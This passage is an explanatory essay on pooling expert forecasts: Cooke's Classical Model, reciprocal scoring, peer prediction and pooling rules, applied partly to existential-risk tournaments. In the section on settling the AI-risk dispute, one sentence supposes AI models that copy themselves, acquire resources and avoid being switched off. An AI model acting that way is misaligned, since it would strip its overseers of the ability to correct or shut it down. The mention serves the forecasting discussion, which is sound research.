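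Weighting the eight experts by performance instead of equally makes little difference. The two experts in the third row have nearly equal weights, so the large gap between the last two rows comes almost entirely from leaving out the other 18 experts. With the 2000–2010 rate added back, the published median for 2100 is 51 cm at 5 °C of warming and 26 cm at 2 °C.

The exact weights also depend partly on luck. With many seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any calibration score between 0 and 1. If two such experts are equally informative, there is an even chance that one will get more than twice the other's weight. Cooke accepts that the usual ten seed questions can reveal only large differences, but such differences are common. In the 33 panels, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. The method therefore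 seems good for screening out badly overconfident experts but not for ranking those who pass. Giving the eight equal weights would have been just as defensible.

### Clemen's objection and Cooke's reply

On the 16 seed questions, the performance-weighted combination of the eight experts had a calibration score of 0.63, while the equally weighted combination of all 20 experts had a score of 0.13. But the same questions had determined the performance weights, so this comparison favours performance weighting. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on questions that were not used to set the weights.

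Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the remaining questions and used those weights to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 panels. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to performance weights would occur about one time in five.

In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) replied that removing a question shifts weight towards the experts who did badly on it. For example, suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If weights are proportional to the probability each expert gave to these results, the two experts get equal weight and the combined forecast is 0.5. If one of the tails is removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combination gives the missing tail a probability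 of only 0.32. If a head is removed instead, the combination gives that head a probability of 0.32, so it does badly whichever toss is removed.

The test exaggerates the problem. The average squared error is 0.46 in the test, but on new tosses of a fair coin the same weights would be on the right side half the time, for an average of 0.28. That is still worse than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5. As in the economic surveys, short records lead to imprecise weights.

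Cooke instead took the 13 usable panels with at least 16 seed questions, split each panel's questions into two halves, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, at least that many wins would happen by chance about one time in 200. Cooke gives a probability of 0.0012, but that is the chance of at least 21 wins. The two halves of a panel involve the same experts, so the comparisons are not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker.

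Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 panels, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) point out large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and earlier published ones.

### Cross-validation on 33 panels

Colson and Cooke analysed 33 panels conducted between 2006 and March 2015, with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions each. They set the weights using 80% of a panel's seed questions, scored the combination on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 panels, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if there were no real difference. The score for performance weights, calibration times information, was typically 1.44 times that for equal weights.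 The ratio was 3.36 when the same questions were used to set and test the weights, so Clemen was right to worry about such comparisons. Cooke and colleagues later added 16 panels to the 33.

On questions not used to set the weights, performance weights had about 75% of the calibration score of equal weights but about twice the information score. Multiplying these ratios gives 1.5, close to the observed ratio of 1.44 for the combined score. Performance weighting therefore scored higher overall because it produced much narrower ranges, despite its worse calibration. Someone planning sea walls might reasonably prefer the wider ranges from equal weights, because an upper limit that is too low could be disastrous.

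One of the seven panels in which equal weights did better is labeled "IceSheets" and is probably the predecessor of the 2018 study. It had ten experts and 11 seed questions. Performance weights scored more than twice as high as equal weights on the questions used to set them, but 12% lower on other questions. A single panel is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the method works unusually well for ice sheets.

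### Calibration or small errors?

Clemen also asked whether the method gives experts an incentive to be honest on every question. Scoring each answer separately, for example by its squared error, could ensure this, but Cooke objects that such scores can favour the wrong expert. For example, two experts might each forecast the chance of rain on 1,000 days, saying 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first expert, it rains on 5% of the days with a 5% forecast, on 15% of the days with a 15% forecast, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. Only the first expert is perfectly calibrated, but the second has the lower average squared error.

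This example shows that the Classical Model's aim differs from minimising expected squared error. The second expert knows in advance whether it will rain but is underconfident. The average squared error is 0.17 for the first expert and 0.08 for the second, so the second is better by the recovery criterion with squared loss. Cooke aims for a probability distribution that is informative and statistically accurate. That is reasonable for judging risk, but the weights that best achieve it may not bring the median closest to the truth.

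Evidence about the median is mixed. Cooke reports that an earlier experiment found no significant difference between the two methods. Colson and Cooke describe a later analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, in which the median from performance weights was closer to the true answer in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions came from overlapping divisions of the seed questions in 62 panels, so they are far from independent.

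### From seed questions to the target

The Classical Model assumes that experts who do well on seed questions will also do well on the target questions. Cross-validation supports a narrower claim, that skill on some seed questions carries over to other seed questions in the same panel. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reports that researchers later observed the target quantities in only a few studies. Colson and Cooke explain that this is rare because people turn to expert judgement when they can't observe the target.

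Some skills are more likely to carry over than others. An expert whose 90% ranges contain only half the answers to questions about recent measurements is probably overconfident about 2100 too. Knowledge of recent measurements is less obviously useful. Bamber and colleagues think their panel's high upper estimates reflect the possibility that warming will trigger instabilities in the ice. Seed questions about today's ice can't show which experts understand an instability that hasn't begun. It is similarly unclear whether short-run accuracy carries over to forecasts of human extinction.

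The ice sheet study shows another way the transfer can fail. Four of the 22 experts had counted all the ice flowing off the land, including ice that would only replace seawater and so would not raise sea level. One of the four had a high calibration score and a large weight. The seed questions had not revealed the mistake. The researchers noticed it because they asked, and they used an ice sheet model to correct that expert's Antarctic figures.

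The weights also don't account for errors that experts share. Each expert's weight depends on their own scores, so two experts who rely on the same flawed theory can both receive a large weight. By contrast, Knutti and colleagues' rule for climate models gives less weight to near-duplicates. Bamber and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by avoiding multiple experts from the same research group.

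### Other signs of a good forecaster

Sometimes there are no seed questions. Scoring probabilities of single events, such as whether a treaty will be signed, takes many more seed questions than scoring percentiles does, and answering them all can tire experts. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) therefore examined whether other signs of quality could provide the weights.

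Hanea and colleagues compared 21 methods of combining forecasts, including the plain average and the median, on questions with known answers. Some methods gave more weight to people who stated narrower ranges around their probabilities, changed their estimates after discussion, or used precise figures such as 63% instead of round ones. Others based weights on the length of people's comments, as a measure of engagement, the number of different reasons they gave, or their results on a quiz about statistics and research methods.

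| Questions | Participants | Number of questions | Average Brier scores of the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a published finding in social science replicate? | 25 | 25 | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Geopolitical events, forecast after structured discussion | 150 | 155 | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| Geopolitical events, from the Good Judgment Project | 4,844 | 304 | 0.06 to 0.08 |

The Brier score measures the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Only the replication questions allowed the use of all 21 methods, because the other data sets lacked information such as written reasons. The researchers formed random groups of ten forecasts from the data of the Good Judgment Project, a team that won a US government forecasting tournament.

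Most methods did better than the plain average, but the differences were small. Weights based on the width of people's ranges did fairly well. Weights based on reasons had relatively poor Brier scores, even though people who gave more reasons were more accurate on average in the same data. Hanea and colleagues suspect that participants, who could talk face to face, didn't write down all their reasons.

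The most consistently successful method moved the plain average closer to 0% or 100%, without using any signs of quality. The researchers used the known outcomes to decide how far to move it, an advantage the method wouldn't have on unanswered questions. It also worked because the plain average was on the right side of 50% more than 84% of the time. If the average had usually been on the wrong side, the adjustment would have made the forecasts worse.

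Hanea and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether weighting by these signs is worthwhile, and that their results may not justify the trouble of setting a quiz. With only 25 replication questions, they could not have detected a small advantage. Weighting this way for a target that nobody will ever observe also requires assuming that the signs of a good forecaster are the same as for elections and replication studies.

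## Extinction risk: judging forecasts by other forecasts

Human extinction has never happened, so there are no seed questions about past cases. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, nevertheless asked 169 people how likely it is. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of the participants were *superforecasters*, who had excellent records of predicting events over short periods. The others were experts in related fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Participants recorded forecasts, argued in teams and revised their numbers, and the institute paid prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasons.

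The table gives the median answers for 2100. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and those for AI come from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The experts in the AI rows are the tournament's roughly 30 AI specialists.

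| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument, with incentives to share the best evidence, did not close these gaps or materially change either side's views.

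Anyone who wants a single number must therefore decide how much weight to give each group. With weight w on the superforecasters' median and 1 − w on the experts', the combined probability of extinction is 6 − 5w per cent. That is 1.5% if the superforecasters get nine tenths of the weight, 3.5% if the groups count equally and 5.5% if the experts get nine tenths. The choice has little effect on squared error, because the gap between 1% and 6% counts the same as the gap between 50% and 55%. But for someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, a 6% risk is six times as large as a 1% risk.

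### Why extinction forecasts can't earn a score

If humanity survives to 2100, the squared error will be 0.0001 for an extinction forecast of 1% and 0.0036 for one of 6%. Survival is only about 1.05 times (0.99/0.94) as probable under the lower forecast as under the higher one. Someone who began equally confident in both would therefore, after most of a century, be only 51% confident in the lower one.

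If extinction happens, nobody will be there to compute the scores, so forecasts can be scored only in worlds that survive, where the best forecast is 0%. A forecaster who believes 6% but wants a good score should therefore write 0%. Ordinary outcomes are unbiased proxies, but here the only outcome anyone can record is "no". This makes the proxy biased, and weights fitted to it would favour whoever gave the lowest number.

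Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extinction risk for such reasons. They propose also measuring how well people predict other forecasters' judgements.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, turned that idea into a procedure. An organiser recruits people with strong records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. The payments are calculated without the target's value. In the terms used for GDP and climate models, the organiser rewards matching in the hope of getting recovery.

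Karger and colleagues' first experiment used questions whose answers would become known, so that they could check the forecasts. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. They were randomly assigned to three groups. One competed for prizes for accuracy, one for prizes for closeness to a panel of 17 superforecasters, and one was eligible for prizes awarded by lottery. The table shows squared errors, scaled so that the lottery group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower values mean more accurate forecasts.

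| Group | Median error of best guesses | Median error of five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lot | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters themselves | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Prizes for matching superforecasters worked almost as well as prizes for accuracy for best guesses, and somewhat less well for the full range of percentiles, where the difference was statistically significant. Both groups did better than the lottery group. The experiment was too small to show that the two kinds of prize are equivalent. The average errors of best guesses were −0.18 with accuracy prizes and −0.12 with matching prizes, a difference of 0.06 with a margin of error of about 0.13. Judging forecasts against those of superforecasters instead of outcomes might lose nothing, or it might lose most of the 0.18 that accuracy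 prizes gained.

These were also easy conditions for the method. Participants predicting the oil price three weeks ahead have no reason to think superforecasters are systematically wrong about it, so their best guess at the panel's answer is also their best guess at the price.

The second experiment was closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid that year and the next, first as things stood and then under 13 possible policies, such as a mask mandate. Each forecaster's prize depended on how close their forecasts were to the other team's median. The teams never communicated, but their rankings of the policies by predicted deaths prevented in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

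Nobody can observe how many people a policy would have saved if the government had adopted it, but the forecasts that assumed no new policies could be checked against official counts. The median forecaster expected 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. The 2020 count was near the forecasters' 75th percentile, so that miss alone is unremarkable. But most of the forecasters erred in the same direction in both years, and a prize for matching other forecasts does not help detect errors that forecasters share.

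Later research supported some of the policy rankings. A study of 114 European regions found that bans on large gatherings did relatively little, and the teams had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from the bottom. They ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but later evidence for such orders was weak. Karger and colleagues point out that their version was stricter than most real orders.

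### Is honesty the best strategy?

One objection to rewarding forecasters for matching each other is that they could agree on any answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize if they all give the same answer. They might all answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them gains by changing their answer alone.

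They solve this by assuming that at least one forecaster, Anna, always does the serious work, and that the others know it. If everyone who works seriously expects to reach the same answer, the others can match Anna only by working seriously too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea using a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the accurate answer is the Schelling point.

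Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical version. Let θ be the unknown true value. Each forecaster does some research and obtains an unbiased estimate of θ, with an error unrelated to anyone else's. A forecaster cares about the truth with strength α and about the prize for matching with strength π, and both losses are squared distances. Setting the slope to zero gives the best report:

f = (α × own best estimate of θ + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π).

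If the others report honestly and their research is unbiased, their expected average equals the forecaster's own best estimate of θ. The two terms in the bracket are then equal, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. A larger prize also makes it worth doing more research.

Suppose that everyone's research contains the same error b, perhaps because they all rely on one flawed theory. If nobody knows this, everyone still reports honestly, the groups still agree, and all the forecasts are wrong by b on average. If one forecaster discovers the error, their own best estimate moves by b, but the average they expect from the others does not. Under the formula, they should report only a fraction α/(α + π) of the correction, so a larger prize reduces dissent even though it increases research. For example, someone who has good reasons to believe 5% when everyone else will say 1%, and who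 cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth, should report 1.8%.

Even without a shared error, the honesty result depends on a technical assumption that forecasters know nothing in common beforehand. Suppose instead that everyone has read the same published estimate, and that it is as precise as each person's own research. An honest forecaster would give each half the weight. Let k be the weight that the forecasters give their own research when each is responding as well as possible to the others, and let r be α/(α + π). A finding of one unit raises a forecaster's estimate of θ by a half, and raises the expected average of the others by only k/2, because they will rely partly on the published number too. So

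k = r/2 + (1 − r)k/2, which gives k = r/(1 + r).

With r at 0.2, forecasters give their own research a sixth of the weight instead of half. If they care only about the prize, they ignore their research and all repeat the published estimate. Karger and colleagues cite a related result by Waggoner and Chen (2014), who found that games of this kind elicit what the players know in common.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that reciprocal scoring could fail if forecasters expect their peers to be biased, hold private information, are lazy, or collude. They recommend large teams that share what they find, to reduce the amount of private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. A large team helps with finding an obscure article, but it helps less with an unpopular argument that everyone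 has heard and most reject. They rely on choosing people with good records to limit bias, which assumes that a good record on elections and economic data carries over to the target.

In a survey after the Covid tournament, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average. So most forecasters were less strategic than would be optimal under the formula, at least with these prizes and a question where they had little reason to expect disagreement.

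### Reciprocal scores in the extinction tournament

The 2022 tournament used a different version for questions beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and, separately, predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. This reduces the pressure to hide disagreement, because a participant can give 10% as their own forecast and 1% as their prediction of the others' forecasts. But it leaves open whether people who predict their peers well are also better at forecasting the world.

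Among the 20% of AI experts with the best reciprocal scores, the median probability of extinction caused by AI was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Among the best-scoring superforecasters, it was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Giving all the weight to the experts who best predicted other people's forecasts would therefore reduce the experts' estimate by a factor of more than 12, based on the forecasts of five people.

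Hadshar warns against reading too much into the superforecasters' better scores. They outscored experts only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members had discussed forecasts with one another a lot. Both groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well.

People also tend to assume that others think as they do. If everyone's guess about a group lies halfway between their own view and the group's actual median, ranking people by reciprocal score is the same as ranking them by how close their own views are to that median. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because the best-scoring superforecasters gave lower probabilities than their own group's median. Still, a low reciprocal score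 may reflect an unusual opinion rather than poor judgement.

### Finding skilled forecasters by comparing many answers

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, also judge forecasters by their peers, but over dozens of questions at once. Their method has three steps:

1. Give every forecaster a peer score, computed from everyone's forecasts on all the questions.
2. Rank the forecasters by that score.
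3. On each question, keep only the top tenth, or the top ten people if that is more, and average their forecasts.

This amounts to giving the selected forecasters equal weights and the rest zero. Wang and colleagues tried five peer scores of two types.

One type builds a substitute for the missing answer. For a yes-or-no question, the *surrogate scoring rule* draws a provisional answer z at random, with a probability of "yes" equal to the average forecast of the other people. This provisional answer is sometimes wrong. If it is wrong with probability e whether the truth is yes or no, and S(z) is the forecaster's squared error when z is treated as the truth, the corrected score is

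[(1 − e) × S(z) − e × S(opposite of z)] / (1 − 2e).

A forecast of 90% has a squared error of 0.01 if the answer is yes and 0.81 if it is no. With an error rate e of 0.2, the corrected score is about −0.26 when z is yes and 1.08 when z is no. If the true answer is yes, z is yes four times out of five, and the score averages 0.8 × (−0.26) + 0.2 × 1.08, which is 0.01 before rounding, the same as the squared error against the true answer. As with squared returns in finance, single scores are very noisy but their average is right. The error rate has to be estimated from patterns in the forecasts across many questions.

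The other type of score measures how much two people's answers agree beyond chance. Suppose two forecasters each say "yes" to half of the questions, and both say "yes" to the same 40% of them. Unrelated answers would coincide on "yes" 25% of the time, so the excess is 15 percentage points. Someone who says "yes" to everything has no excess agreement with anybody, so these scores don't reward the lazy agreement that worries critics of reciprocal scoring.

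Both types require the questions to be independent and similar in kind, so that a forecaster's accuracy on one is evidence of their accuracy on the others. They also require, as in triple collocation, that different forecasters' errors be unrelated given the true answer. Some of the scores further require the crowd to be right more often than wrong, because a forecaster who is always wrong provides as much information as one who is always right.

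Wang and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of questions with known answers, from two forecasting competitions and a group of experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, where answering 50% to every question scores 0.5. The plain average scored 0.290 across the 14 sets. Averaging only the forecasters with the best peer scores cut this by more than a fifth, to between 0.221 and 0.230 depending on which of five peer scores was used. Each of the five did significantly better than the plain average on at least eight sets and significantly worse on one.

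The results varied a lot between sets, as these four examples show.

| Source of the questions | Forecasters | Questions | Plain average | Best peer scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project | 1,409 | 94 | 0.21 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 551 | 80 | 0.18 | 0.19 to 0.20 |
| MIT, a set with a large gain | 32 | 50 | 0.35 | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| MIT, a set with a loss | 20 | 90 | 0.47 | 0.52 to 0.54 |

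In the last row, selecting people by their peers did worse than answering 50% every time. The competition data are also favourable to the method. Wang and colleagues used each person's final forecast, and the majority was on the right side of 86% to 96% of the questions, so agreeing with the majority was a good sign of accuracy.

Both assumptions are doubtful for extinction. A question about the price of hydrogen in 2024 differs in kind from one about humanity's survival. The forecasters' errors are probably related too. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. A general outlook on how fragile the world is could produce that pattern. A peer score would treat agreement from a shared outlook as evidence of knowledge and favour the more common outlook, just as the principal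 component favoured the two analysts who both followed tax receipts.

### Asking what other people will say

Other methods collect each person's answer and their prediction of everyone else's answers, then use the gap between the two. Unlike reciprocal scoring, these methods do not treat the majority as the standard. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed choosing the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people give than the crowd predicted.

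When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and that 60% say yes even though it isn't. Someone who starts undecided and leans towards yes should be 60% confident in yes and expect 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people to say yes. Someone who leans towards no should be 20% confident in yes and expect 66%. The crowd's average prediction is then about 73%. Only 60% actually say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer.

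The method works here because every prediction is a mixture of 90%, the share voting yes if yes is true, and 60%, the share voting yes if no is true. The actual share is one of those two extremes, so it falls below the average prediction if the answer is no and above it if the answer is yes, whatever the majority thinks. A 60% vote alone doesn't show which answer is right, but the predictions show what vote people would expect under each answer. People who know about Harrisburg also know that many others don't, so they predict the majority's mistake, while those who are mistaken don't expect a minority to disagree.

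According to MIT, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority votes and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted votes in tests that covered state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices.

For probabilities, the same information can show how much of an average comes from evidence that everyone shares. Suppose that the shared evidence points to 20% and that the private evidence, if pooled, would point to 60%, the correct probability. Each forecaster gives half the weight to the shared evidence and half to their own, so the average forecast is 40%. Averaging cancels the errors in the private evidence but counts the shared evidence again in every forecast. Someone whose own forecast is 40% expects the others to average 30%, halfway between 20% and 40%. The average prediction of the others' forecasts is therefore 30%. Palley and Soll (2019) recommend doubling the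 average forecast and subtracting this average prediction, which gives 50% and removes half of the error.

The gain is less reliable in practice. On the seven MIT sets, Palley and Soll's method scored about 0.42, slightly worse than the plain average's 0.41, though it did better on four of the seven. The best peer score reached 0.32 on the same sets without the extra question. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) uses people's predictions of others' answers to find the experts when nobody has a track record.

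Moving the average forecast away from 50% was the most consistently successful method in Hanea and colleagues' comparison, but it can make the forecast worse if people share a biased starting point. This problem is especially relevant to small probabilities. In *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, Peker and Wilkening (2025) first estimate the starting point from what each person believes about the average forecast, and then adjust the average. In the example, someone at 40% expects an average of 30% and someone at 60% expects 40%. On a straight line through these two points, only someone at 20% would expect the average to match their own forecast, so 20% is the shared starting point.

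The choice of starting point can reverse the direction of the adjustment. If the average probability of extinction is 3%, and we double its distance from a starting point of 50% in log odds, the result is about 0.1%. But if everyone started at 1% and their private evidence moved them up to 3%, doubling the distance from 1% gives about 9%. We can't determine which starting point is appropriate from the forecasts alone, but we might be able to if we also know what people believe about each other's forecasts.

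These methods require forecasters to understand roughly how their peers' evidence relates to the truth. That is plausible for state capitals, where some people know the answer. On extinction risk, the most worried participants misjudged what others thought. Perhaps nobody has decisive evidence either, and asking forecasters to predict others' answers can only uncover knowledge that a minority already holds.

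### What the resolved questions showed

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk, so those 38 questions are of little use as seed questions for weighting the extinction forecasts. Superforecasters and domain experts were also about equally accurate, so weights based on these results would be roughly equal for the two groups.

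The picture changes if one looks only at AI. Its progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on the MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on the MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on the QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

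The Olympiad result alone was 3.7 times as probable under the experts' forecast. Multiplying the ratios for all four rows gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this is valid only if the four events were independent. All four reflect the same rapid improvement in AI models, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. An analyst who considers AI questions the relevant test for AI risk would favour the experts, but one who uses all 38 questions would favour neither group. Analysts can't determine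 from the accuracy data which set of questions is relevant.

The median forecast across all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. This supports averaging, although extrapolating the current trend did at least as well as the median. The next group of questions will resolve in 2030.

Newer forecasts have not all erred in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark. The best score was 72% when the forecasts were made. Some forecasters expected it to reach about 90% by the end of the year, but it reached roughly 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a panel of experts who will forecast AI progress repeatedly, which should produce a longer record of errors.

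### Can a short-run question settle the dispute?

The institute looked for one in a follow-up study with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that the best single question due to resolve by 2030 would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

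One reason is that the sceptics consider the most informative events very unlikely. They said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But they gave this finding a probability of about 1%, so on average they expected it to raise their estimate by less than 0.01 percentage points. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, one group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 40% and the other at 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, and a weighted average of their two estimates for 2100 would hide this.

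### Sceptics and defenders

Critics have good reasons to distrust the medians themselves. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup, and that movement has a strong interest in existential risk. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A different recruiting method could have produced a different expert median, and no weights applied afterwards would correct for that.

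The wording of the question may matter even more. When the institute surveyed members of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in a million" instead of percentages lowered their estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An institute employee expected a much smaller effect on tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. Nobody had tested that, and even a much smaller effect could exceed the sixfold gap between the two groups.

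Karger concedes in the interview that researchers don't know how to elicit very low probabilities, and that the numbers may be too high or too low. The defence is that policymakers already rely on such probabilities without stating them. Published medians let someone say how far they disagree and why, and repeated surveys can show how opinion changes, as the Survey of Professional Forecasters does for inflation. For these uses, the medians only need to describe what participants believe.

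Some decisions also don't require choosing between the groups' forecasts. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI, even though their estimates of the probability that AI would cause extinction differed by a factor of eight.

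## Rules for pooling probabilities that need no outcomes

Superforecasters and domain experts differed sixfold on the probability of extinction, and individual experts can differ by much more. Suppose expert A gives an event a probability of 0.1%, expert B 1% and expert C 20%, and no outcome will ever show who was closest. Three common rules combine these probabilities as follows.

| Rule | Pooled probability |
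|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.0% |
| Median | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% |

The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the three experts' odds are about 0.001, 0.0101 and 0.25. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.0136, which corresponds to a probability of 1.3%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (the *log odds*) and converting back gives the same result.

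*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of methods that look for the distribution closest to all the experts' distributions. This criterion doesn't determine which pooling rule to use, because the closest distribution depends on how one measures distance. The average minimizes the total squared distance from the three probabilities, the median minimizes the total absolute distance, and the geometric mean of odds minimizes the total squared distance in log odds.

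### Splitting the event into causes

Another approach is to list properties, or *axioms*, that any sensible pooling rule should have, and see which rules have them. Suppose the experts also say whether disease or war would cause the event.

| | Disease | War | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Expert B | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Expert C | 1% | 19% | 20% |
| Plain average | 0.53% | 6.50% | 7.03% |
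| Geometric pool | 0.38% | 0.49% | 0.87% |

With more than two possibilities, the geometric pool takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each one, then rescales the results to sum to one. Here the possibilities are disease, war and neither.

A rule is *consistent under marginalisation* if pooling the parts and then adding them up gives the same answer as pooling the totals. The average is consistent in this sense. The geometric pool isn't. It gives 0.87% if we ask about causes and 1.34% if we ask only about the total, even though each expert's probability for the total is the same in both cases. Splitting an event into causes can only lower its geometric pool or leave it the same, so whoever writes the questions can influence the pooled probability.

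Koliander and colleagues prove that a rule with this property must be a weighted average if it also keeps any opinion that all the experts share. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, also sees the geometric pool's dependence on detail as a reason to prefer averaging. In his example, two epidemiologists give probabilities of 50% and 90% to a flu pandemic in 2019 or 2020, but divide them differently between the two years. Two reasonable versions of geometric pooling give 74.3% and 72.8%, while averaging always gives 70%.

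But the details may contain useful information. In an example from *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a man asks two professors where Richard Nixon legally lives and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial theory seriously, the man has good reason to ignore that professor's answer about the residence too. A rule that is consistent under marginalisation can't ignore that answer for this reason, because it pools the answers about the residence in the same way whatever else the professors believe.

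### New evidence that everyone accepts

Now suppose new evidence arrives, and all three experts agree that it is ten times as probable if the event will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each expert multiplies their odds by ten. We could pool the updated probabilities, or pool the old ones and update the result.

| Rule | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 27% | 43% |
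| Geometric mean of odds | 12% | 12% |

A pooling rule is *externally Bayesian* if updating every expert's probabilities on the same evidence and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. The geometric mean of odds has this property because multiplying each expert's odds by ten also multiplies their geometric mean by ten. Koliander and colleagues report a proof that only geometric pools are externally Bayesian if the pooled probability of each possibility may depend only on the experts' probabilities for it, apart from rescaling. The weights in these pools can be equal or unequal, but *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) adds that they must sum to one. If they summed to 1.5, evidence that should multiply the odds by ten would multiply the pooled odds by about 32.

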